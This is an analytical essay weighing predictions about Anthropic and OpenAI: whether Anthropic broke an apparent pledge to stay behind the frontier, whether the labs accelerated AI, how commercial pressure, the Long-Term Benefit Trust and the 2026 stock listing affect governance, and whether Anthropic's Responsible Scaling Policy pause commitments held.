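Anthropic's public statements on speed were cautious but loosely worded. In a March 2023 essay, the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

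Amodei made similar remarks in interviews. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic had not caused the "big acceleration" of the previous winter, when ChatGPT appeared and Google reacted. On a Future of Life Institute podcast he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than those of other organisations, but that safety work needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". He never said that Anthropic would stay slightly behind, though a listener could easily conclude that it meant to.

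In private he seems to have gone further. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's post has since disappeared, but it is quoted elsewhere, including in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the company.

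The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a more detailed account. He had talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. As he understood the policy, Anthropic would invest heavily and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best models to the public and wait for somebody else to move first. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4. In late 2025, Mikhail Samin reported that Nishad Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh was a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early investor.

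Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023, remembers it differently. He had often talked to its senior staff before joining, and had heard of such a policy only once, from someone outside the company. He recalled employees saying that they wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work, which he took as general thoughts about strategy. In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, he attributed the rest to an honest miscommunication and "a game of telephone". Another participant offered to bet against this explanation, and a third said an Anthropic employee had confirmed that the idea was widespread in 2022. Hubinger had seen the employee's message and thought this description of it was inaccurate.

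### The 2023 plea and the fundraising deck

In early 2023 an anonymous poster on the Effective Altruism Forum pleaded with Anthropic not to release Claude. The argument in the thread was that a release would speed up an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Readers disliked the post, and its author deleted most of it but insisted that somebody had needed to say it. One reader suspected that people at Anthropic were already weighing concerns like this.

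Anthropic released Claude, and the race between Google and Microsoft did speed up. But Google had declared its code red over ChatGPT before Claude was available, so the race might well have sped up even if Anthropic had listened to the warning and not released Claude. The sequence of events therefore can't show whether Claude's release had the effect that was predicted.

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic fundraising deck. The company planned to build a "frontier model" ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. Anthropic also predicted in the deck that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

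On LessWrong, one reader called this terrible news, and another said it reminded them of warning signs people had ignored before FTX collapsed. A third saw only an "arms jog", with Anthropic keeping pace with everyone else.

Estimates of training computation support the third reader's view. Anthropic estimated in the deck that training would take about 10²⁵ operations, which TechCrunch described as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models. Readers pointed out that TechCrunch's comparison was wrong. Google's Minerva had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022, roughly a third as many. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released the month before TechCrunch's article, had used about 2.2 × 10²⁵, with a plausible range from 1 to 5 × 10²⁵. Anthropic was therefore planning to use about as much computation as OpenAI had used to train a model it was already selling.

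The sentence about nobody catching up is harder to reconcile with what Moskovitz and Gwern remembered. One critic argued that Amodei must have misled either his investors or his friends in AI safety. Gwern replied that both accounts could be true. He argued that a company can lead in private while selling only its second-best model. Newcomers would stay away, he thought, because the leaders could cut prices or release what they had been holding back. He imagined a stable market led by two companies, with Anthropic second. The critic still found it hard to believe that investors would put in billions on those terms.

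### Claude 3 and the rankings

Anthropic announced the Claude 3 models in March 2024. In the launch post, it said the largest, Opus, beat its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Critics said the release broke the company's word, and the accounts by Moskovitz and Gwern became public in the argument that followed.

That argument mixed three separate claims: that Anthropic had reached the frontier, that it had broken a promise by doing so, and that it was making powerful AI arrive sooner. A reader can accept the first and reject the other two.

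It was debatable whether Opus reached the frontier in March 2024. One defender of Anthropic noted that it clearly beat the original GPT-4 only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and did worse than a version of GPT-4 from the previous November. On that view, Anthropic had matched what OpenAI released a year earlier. Over the following weeks, after people had used the model more, one critic decided that it had meaningfully advanced the frontier after all.

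They also disagreed about whether a launch post counts as evidence. One commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* was inclined to ignore marketing, since every company exaggerates and the technical staff often disagree with what marketing writes. Another replied that nobody could hold a company to anything if its own public statements did not count. Independent tests are the better source for checking a prediction about capability, but Amodei had also said Anthropic should avoid "hype", and the advertisement itself is the evidence of whether it kept that promise.

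By late 2026 there was little left to debate about the first claim. On 1 September Claude Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis index with 66 points, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, in which private or withheld test material makes up 60 percent of the total, so companies have less chance to train on the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's best model scored 50. In November Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked that model first of 74, with 65. (The September score comes from the older index, so 66 and 65 do not show a decline.)

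The rankings are only an average of tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. They cover only models that outsiders can try, so they can't show who has trained the most capable model in private. The one-point lead in October was also close to a tie. But pushing the frontier means releasing or training a model more capable than any rival's, and by these rankings Anthropic did so repeatedly that autumn.

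During the Claude 3 argument, a critic reported that several Anthropic employees no longer felt bound by any earlier commitment and expected the company to advance the frontier unambiguously if it got the chance. That forecast proved correct. Another commenter wrote, also after the launch, that no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment would keep such a promise for long. This came too late to predict Claude 3, but it fits later events well.

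It is too early to judge the deck's forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in October, which looks something like the market Gwern had imagined, although Anthropic was first. Only one point separated the two companies, so neither was far ahead of the other. Whether Google or anyone else can catch up depends on models that nobody has built yet.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

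Anthropic no longer follows the policy that Gwern described. Amodei now argues that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence anyone. If "Anthropic will release only second-best models" was a forecast, it was wrong. Whether it was also a promise depends on the exact wording, which nobody recorded at the time.

One LessWrong user, more sympathetic to Anthropic than most, distinguished between current intentions, commitments that extreme events might override, and solemn vows. The user thought people in AI safety tend to hear a vow when someone has only described an intention. The published record fits that reading, since "We do not wish to advance the rate" expresses a wish, and critics had treated this one line in a long essay as if it were a contract. Some employees similarly told a critic that holding back had been a strategic priority for a time but never an explicit policy.

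The private record fits that explanation less well. Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people who had no evident reason to invent the same story, and Moskovitz had money at stake. Several critics said they formed their impression from Anthropic employees over years, not from Amodei alone. If this was a misunderstanding, it lasted a long time and helped the company with donors and recruits, and nobody senior corrected it in public. However, the detailed accounts appeared only after Claude 3, more than a year after Gwern's conversation. Angry people may also remember an intention as firmer than it was.

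Another commenter listed six possible explanations: listeners read too much into Amodei's words, he phrased them carelessly, he changed his mind, he was deliberately vague, he lied, or he deceived himself. The commenter argued that outsiders don't need to choose among them, because all but the first are reasons to discount Amodei's other reassurances. On this view, even an honest speaker who leaves important supporters with a false belief is a poor guide to what the company will do.

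Anthropic could have settled much of this in 2024 by saying whether it had dropped such a policy or never had one, as several people asked it to. Some defenders pointed out that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to stay behind other labs. But that policy dates from September 2023, eleven months after Gwern's conversation, so it doesn't show what Anthropic's policy was at the time.

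The charge that Anthropic broke a public promise is unsupported, because no public text contains the promise. Whether Amodei broke a private promise can't be determined without knowing the words he used. But the testimony is good enough to believe that he gave at least two people reason to expect restraint, and the company later abandoned that restraint without telling them.

### Whether the labs made AI arrive sooner

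Reaching the frontier does not by itself speed up the field. A lab could match its rivals every year while they all advance exactly as fast as they would have without it. The quantity in dispute is a difference between two dates:

Speed-up = (date AI reaches a given level without the lab) − (date it reaches that level with the lab)

The first date is counterfactual, so people have to estimate it from what rivals were planning and why they changed their plans.

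The time a competitor takes to match a lab's new model can understate or overstate how much the lab sped up the field. Suppose Google matches the model in six months. If Google hurried because of the model, or learned from it how to build its own, it might have taken years without the lab. But if the lab had not existed, its staff and chips might have gone to Google, and the delay would have been shorter than six months.

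In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who opposes the labs, made the fullest case that they had greatly sped up the race. He drew heavily on Hao's book and said he was not offering a balanced analysis. His argument starts at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training AI from human preferences, which later helped to make chatbots usable. Amodei then wanted language models good enough to discuss human values with people, and helped to scale up GPT-2. For GPT-3 he insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when students in leading university labs felt lucky to have ten. Some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually. In 2020 his group published "scaling laws", which described how performance improves with more data, computing power and model size, and then a paper on GPT-3. Ellen says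 competitors learned what to do from these publications.

He then argues that nobody else was about to do it. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models are based on, but its executives turned down a proposal by Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, to pool computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds after ChatGPT came out, and Chinese companies and most investors also waited until then. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

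Parts of this are well supported. The code red shows that one lab's release changed a rival's plans, and Hao's account of the rejected proposal suggests that Google would have been slower without that release. But the same account shows that senior people at Google and DeepMind had already concluded from GPT-3 that bigger models were worth building. Google had the design, the money and the chips, so "a few years" could easily be one year or five.

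Most of Ellen's evidence also concerns OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, so it counts against the people who founded Anthropic more than against the decision to found it. Ellen conceded that nothing Anthropic had released by late 2024 was a major advance on the state of the art. He objected to the direction of its work, because it was first with a very long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and first to release an agent that operated a computer's browser. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic, but did not have time to list the errors.

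The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it held back a version of Claude in 2022. If it had released that model in the summer, the boom might have started some months before ChatGPT. Amodei deserves some credit for this, although Ellen would answer that without GPT-3 there would have been no boom to delay.

Jaan Tallinn, an investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, replied to Ellen that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. He thought the founders had turned to people like him because they did not want the profit motive to dominate their early strategy. It was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined. He granted that investors who shared the founders' concerns might have helped with early recruiting, and that his investment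 might have signalled approval. The computer scientist Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest partly to avoid sending that signal.

Tallinn's reply is persuasive about his own money, though he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. But Ellen asked a broader question. Money is easy to replace, but if the small group that had built GPT-3 had gone back to universities in 2021, other investors could not have bought the same experience elsewhere.

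Supporters also offer a version of the argument that rivals would have moved anyway, based on how investors behave. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that a company with the only first-rate model can charge high prices, so investors will pay a great deal for a share of it. If several companies have equally good models, nobody knows which will win, and investors expect smaller profits. The post compares OpenAI alone receiving X billion dollars with OpenAI and Anthropic receiving X/3 billion each. In the second case, total investment would be 2X/3 billion instead of X billion, and Claude 3 would have slowed the race.

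That depends entirely on competition shrinking the total. If a second strong company convinces investors that the technology is real, each might raise more than half of X, and the total would grow. One critic doubted that Anthropic had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise money. Anthropic's computing deals alone, worth $500 billion by Calvin's count, make it hard to believe that the total is shrinking. During the Claude 3 argument, somebody suggested testing the underlying idea by predicting how much less money Anthropic would raise if its models came out a given number of months behind OpenAI's, but nobody gave any figures.

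Some people accept that the labs sped up AI development but deny that this was bad. Early OpenAI staff worried about a "hardware overhang", in which slow AI development lets cheap chips accumulate until somebody uses them all at once, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Starting earlier would then make progress smoother. Christiano has since written that this effect seems to have been real and probably outweighs what AI safety researchers would have gained from slower progress. Ellen replies that the labs' own demand led Nvidia to produce more chips, so racing ahead added to the stockpile.

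The second argument, a familiar one among supporters, is that somebody less worried would otherwise build AI. A LessWrong user who made this argument to Ellen called any delay a smaller side effect. The two sides disagree widely about how useful the extra time would be. Ellen believes that no safety work at Anthropic could make up for the lost years, while the user thought that most critics value delay far too highly.

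People's views on these questions do not always match their opinion of Amodei. One commenter thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but also thought its leaders had been either dishonest about whether they would do so or negligently bad at predicting their own actions.

| Who | When | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | December 2015 | Everyone will get whatever OpenAI develops | Not borne out |
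| Alexander | December 2015 | If OpenAI publishes everything, the least careful developer will set the pace | Cannot be resolved |
| *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* | 2017 | OpenAI will draw DeepMind into a race | Borne out |
| *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* | 2017 | Published results will create new, less careful competitors | Partly borne out |
| *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* | 2017 | Long-run safety groups will struggle for money and talent | Cannot be resolved |
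| Amodei, as Gwern remembers it | October 2022 | Anthropic will release only second-best models | Not borne out |
| Anonymous forum post | Early 2023 | Releasing Claude will speed up the race between Google and Microsoft | Cannot be resolved |
| Anthropic's fundraising deck | April 2023 | Nobody will catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026 | Too early to say |
| Anthropic employees, as a critic reported | 2024 | Anthropic will clearly advance the frontier if it can | Borne out |

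## Predictions about commercial pressure

Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and investors usually want a return. In 2015, OpenAI's founders thought they had avoided this problem because they had donors and no shareholders. They described their research as "free from financial obligations" and therefore better able to focus on human benefit.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI operated solely as a non-profit for a little over three years. In March 2019 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company created to raise the billions of dollars OpenAI expected to need for computing power and staff. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the original non-profit, whose board would govern the company. Only a minority of the board could hold a stake, and those members could not vote when investors'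 interests might conflict with the non-profit's mission.

The founders were wrong in 2015 if they meant that their research would stay free of financial obligations, since even a capped return is an obligation. The 2019 announcement implied a new forecast that the cap and the board's control would last. Readers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that a hundredfold return was hardly a limit. Brockman replied that human-level AI could create far more value than any existing company, in which case a cap would matter.

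OpenAI gave up the cap, so the predictions about it can no longer be tested. In May 2025 Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of it. The foundation gained a large share of any ordinary success but lost its claim to returns above the caps. That claim would have been worth most if OpenAI had succeeded on the scale Brockman described.

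The non-profit kept control of the company, at least in law. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every company director. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that this was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

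OpenAI's board had already tried to use its power once. On 17 November 2023 it fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Anyone who had predicted that the non-profit board could overrule the company's management was right about its legal authority, but the board could not make its decision last. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the episode is an imperfect test of whether safety can prevail over profit. Still, a board that could not keep Altman out would probably have had as much trouble stopping a profitable product.

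### What Anthropic expected money to do

Anthropic's supporters expected it to need investors, but they predicted that it could earn money without letting commercial interests determine its decisions. Anthropic explained how this might work when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If the company could not build its next model until its safeguards were ready, it would have a commercial reason to finish them and to fund safety research. A LessWrong reader replied that they did not find this argument convincing.

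The prediction was partly right, since Anthropic developed ASL-3 protections while the rule was in force. But the incentive to develop safeguards depended on the strength of that rule. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, and unready safeguards have since been much less of a risk to its next product than they were under the policy as written in 2023.

In July 2025, Dario Amodei explained to staff, in a message obtained by *Wired*, why Anthropic was seeking money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that investors who might put in more money later would gain some influence over the company, and that their requests would then be harder to refuse. He proposed to find out how much the company could raise without making concessions, and then to "hold firm if they ask". Outsiders can't check this forecast about his own conduct, because they don't know what any investor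 has asked for.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main safeguard against its investors was supposed to be the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has up to five members, who have no financial stake in the company and would in time choose most of its directors. Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

When Anthropic gave details of the trust in 2023, one LessWrong commenter tentatively believed that it would help the company act responsibly. The commenter generally had confidence in Anthropic and guessed that some of the trustees would have refused to join a sham. The commenter also noted that the public knew little about what could make the trust lose its powers. A large enough majority of investors could amend the arrangement, but Anthropic had apparently not said how large that majority had to be.

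Doubts about the trust grew in 2024. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told *Time* that directors chosen by the trust had the same duties to stockholders as other directors. He had also said that what happened at OpenAI could never happen at Anthropic. That might reassure a business customer, but it is bad news for anyone relying on the trust to remove a reckless chief executive. A second LessWrong commenter thought Israel was probably wrong about the law, since the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss its chief executive for the public's benefit and defend the decision in court. But the commenter still had "serious doubts" that the trust would be a meaningful check. At that point the trust could appoint three of the five directors but had appointed only one, and none of its members had technical expertise in AI.

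By October 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors, so the company kept that part of its plan. But the trust was slow to use this right. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him five months later (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Amodei, normally breaks ties, so his side could win any evenly split vote.

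Outsiders also can't read all the rules that govern the trust. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, which suggests that the trust is stronger than some sceptics feared. But Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to choose particular directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, also calls the trust opaque, but adds that it can stop company decisions.

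The trustees have also changed. The original five included the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The members in late October were Neil Shah, who works in global health; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

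I know of no public case in which the trust stopped something that Anthropic's managers wanted to do.

 

That record is consistent with a weak trust, but also with one that settled its disagreements in private or never had reason to object. It is therefore too early to say whether the sceptics' prediction was right, although the five months with an empty seat are some evidence for it.

### Growth and the stock market listing

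Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz thought even this growth was slow for the company. Nolan reports that it now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told him that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay for this only if it keeps growing or keeps finding investors. None of this proves that revenue determines what the company does.

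Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares in November at $83 each, raising $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Several of the seven also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

The offer price of $83 per share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts its value at the end of the first day at $1.3 trillion, with a closing price of $97, while Nolan puts it at about $1.76 trillion. They probably counted the shares differently. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 per share implies about 18 billion shares, which would be worth about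 $1.75 trillion at $97. Nolan reports that the value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

Before the listing, Anthropic gave its seven founders a special class of stock that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that this was the first time the company's leaders had extra voting power, and that it was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. If a majority of the founders agree, they can elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Otherwise, their special shares follow the votes of ordinary shareholders.

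The founders also gained some influence over the trust's side of the board. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), describes one of the trust's four seats as "designated". If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The other six seats are split evenly between the two sides, so the designated director could decide a divided vote. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq would normally require to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

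Supporters can fairly point out that Anthropic went public without giving new shareholders the power to vote out the founders or force them to release a model. But the founders' voting control doesn't protect the company from the cost of computing power or pressure from competitors. It also leaves the public more dependent on the founders' judgment. Stokel-Walker asked Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that the decision must go to the board.

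Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's stock market listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics think the listing will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. The shares have traded for only two weeks, so it is too early to judge either prediction.

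### Samin's forecasts

Mikhail Samin's November 2025 post is mostly a list of complaints about Anthropic's past. It also includes questions for the company's employees, and he clearly expected particular answers. If we treat those answers as forecasts, the results as of early December 2026 are mixed.

Samin asked whether Anthropic's leaders would keep their commitments if doing so meant falling behind in the race, and he evidently thought they would not. His forecast came true three months later, when the company cited its competitors in dropping its pause commitment, the promise that mattered most to his readers.

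He also questioned whether the leaders would draw employees' attention to the promises they dropped, since he had documented earlier changes to the policy that Anthropic did not announce. He was wrong about the largest change since his post, because Anthropic published its reasons for it and Jared Kaplan defended it in public.

He claimed more broadly that the leaders' positions "consistently shift in OpenAI's direction". Dropping the pause commitment fits that pattern, but Anthropic's dispute with the US military, which began a few months after he wrote, does not.

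Finally, Samin thought Anthropic's governance was unlikely to withstand strong pressure "when it matters the most". It is too early to judge this prediction, which, like Yudkowsky's rule about how things end up, has no deadline. Samin also suspected that an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent the trust's directors from firing the chief executive. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the agreement.

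### The dispute with the Department of War

In February 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

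Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. After it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cost the company billions in revenue that year. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the order, though Altman said the deal included similar limits.

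The dispute was still going on when Anthropic was preparing to go public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company had asked for a full-court rehearing of its case over the label. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It said it expected to keep speaking out and backing political groups anyway.

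This is strong evidence against the crudest version of the critics' forecast, that Anthropic will abandon a principle whenever keeping it costs money. Anthropic refused even though OpenAI was ready to take its place and it knew it could lose a powerful customer.

The cost of the refusal is less clear. The contract's full value was only a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The finance chief's much larger estimate came in a lawsuit, where the company had reason to stress the damage. Some of the publicity also helped, and Claude became the top free app on Apple's US chart that weekend.

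Critics can also reply that one stand does not show how Anthropic would act if its whole business were at stake. It could refuse the military's terms and still sell Claude to everyone else, but giving up building more capable models would be harder. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Abandoning the plan because it was too dangerous would be a much harder test of the supporters' prediction than the dispute with the Department of War was.

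| Who | When | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Its research will stay free from financial obligations | Not borne out |
| OpenAI | March 2019 | The profit cap and the non-profit's control will last | Partly borne out |
| Hacker News readers | March 2019 | The cap is too high to limit anyone | Cannot be resolved |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Commercial incentives will draw money into safety work | Partly borne out |
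| Anthropic | September 2023 | The trust will gain the right to elect most of the board | Borne out |
| LessWrong commenter | After May 2024 | The trust will not be a meaningful check | Cannot be resolved |
| Amodei | July 2025 | Anthropic will hold firm if investors ask for concessions | Cannot be resolved |
| Samin | November 2025 | Leaders will drop promises that would make them fall behind | Borne out |
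| Samin | November 2025 | Leaders will not draw attention to the promises they drop | Not borne out |
| Samin | November 2025 | Anthropic will keep moving in OpenAI's direction | Partly borne out |
| Samin | November 2025 | Its governance will fail when it matters most | Too early to say |
| Kahn | October 2026 | The listing will put more pressure on Anthropic's governance | Too early to say |

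## Predictions about keeping promises to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop work on its next model under stated conditions. Stopping could lose the company its place among the leading labs, a greater loss than the one customer it lost by refusing the military's terms. Within weeks, people were predicting whether it would keep the promise. Several argued publicly over the wording, and one opened a prediction market, so this promise is better documented than any other in the dispute.

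### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) called the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and said that the framework would "evolve over time". On the second page, in large bold type, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their AI Safety Level (ASL). "Scaling" means training larger and more capable models. The "and/or" left room for Anthropic to delay only deployment and continue training.

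For ASL-3 models, the most demanding conditions concerned preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic promised security strong enough that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state would find the theft expensive.

Anthropic also wrote that dangerous models at other companies would not excuse dangerous models of its own. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic said it would consult governments before loosening its rules and explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

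### "A reasonable chance"

Evan Hubinger, who helped draft the policy, argued in October 2023 that such policies were "pauses done right", because anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and a policy can state that condition. He described a path in which labs promise to stop at certain levels of capability, governments turn those promises into law, and labs that can't show they understand their most dangerous models "get blocked on scaling". He presented this as one way things could go well, not necessarily what he expected, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

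He also thought it helped that the strictest conditions applied only to future models, since labs give up future value more readily than present value. But this was also a reason to expect trouble later, when keeping the promise would mean giving up present value. One reader, who defended the Future of Life Institute's call for an industry-wide pause, replied that a company pausing on its own would face "the exact same competitive pressures" that were driving the race. The reader argued that those pressures would discourage it from pausing and, if it did pause, push it to resume as soon as possible.

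Oliver Habryka doubted that the policy could cause a pause. He and Hubinger argued about it under a post by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of these policies. Habryka said the security conditions were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked. Completing it would be expensive, but he could see no realistic case in which Anthropic wanted to continue scaling and was unable to. He compared the policy to OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research, which he said was also expensive but which nobody would call a commitment to pause.

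Hubinger replied that Anthropic had to finish the security work before it had an ASL-3 model, so if the model was ready first, the company would have to wait. He granted that this was a fairly weak commitment and that much depended on how Anthropic later defined ASL-4. But he saw "a reasonable chance" that the existing security commitments would lead to a pause. He didn't know whether Anthropic would announce one, and he suggested a prediction market.

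### The market

Habryka (2023) opened *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments … cause them to pause scaling for at least one month?* on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. The question covered the commitments as they stood on 28 October 2023. He and Hubinger would decide together whether those commitments had caused Anthropic to delay scaling, or the development of more powerful systems, for at least a month. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in turn, including Nate Soares, Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. At Hubinger's request, the market would stay open until Anthropic reached ASL-4, unless both men decided sooner that the answer would not change.

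Somebody asked how the market would resolve if Anthropic dropped the commitments. Habryka answered that he could still resolve it as "Yes" if the replacements were roughly strictly stronger. If the commitments had changed in other ways, he would resolve it as "No", because the original ones "did indeed not really matter".

| Date | Chance of a pause, according to traders | Brier score if no pause came |
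|---|---|---|
| Undated early price | 35% | 0.12 |
| February 2025 | 21% | 0.04 |
| October 2025 | 11% | 0.01 |
| April 2026 | About 0% | About 0 |

The falling price is consistent with Anthropic turning on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without announcing a pause, and with the shrinking time left for one. Only about 30 people traded, so the early price is weak evidence of what informed observers believed.

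One trader objected to the one-month threshold. The trader thought Anthropic was fairly likely to notice dangerous capabilities, pause for a month or two, make some "token effort" at safety and carry on, but put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems at about 5 percent.

Under the rule that Habryka gave in advance, Anthropic's removal of the commitment in February 2026 resolves the question as "No". He was right about the outcome, but his reasoning in 2023 was only partly right. He had said that Anthropic could always complete the checklist, but in a later post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he argued that it probably hadn't. A model's weights are only as secure as the companies whose computers hold them. Habryka read the policy as a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams at those companies, and he doubted that Anthropic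 could. If he was right, Anthropic kept going despite falling short of its own standard, which is worse for the policy than the harmless checklist he had first described.

### How the promise changed

Anthropic loosened the exception for competitors in version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect in October 2024. Under the new version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. In that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. One LessWrong user called this a reversal of the 2023 policy. Another thought the change was small, since the policy had always had an emergency exception. But that exception originally required something like a rogue state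 and an imminent catastrophe, and version 2.0 extended it to ordinary careless competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect in May 2025, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Drake Thomas said that by January 2025, staff already had wide access to early discussion of a replacement, something like version 3.0. For about thirteen months, Anthropic had a public commitment that people inside the company were considering dropping. This doesn't prove bad faith, because companies often discuss changes they never make, but anyone who took a job or supported the company because of the promise would have wanted to know about those discussions.

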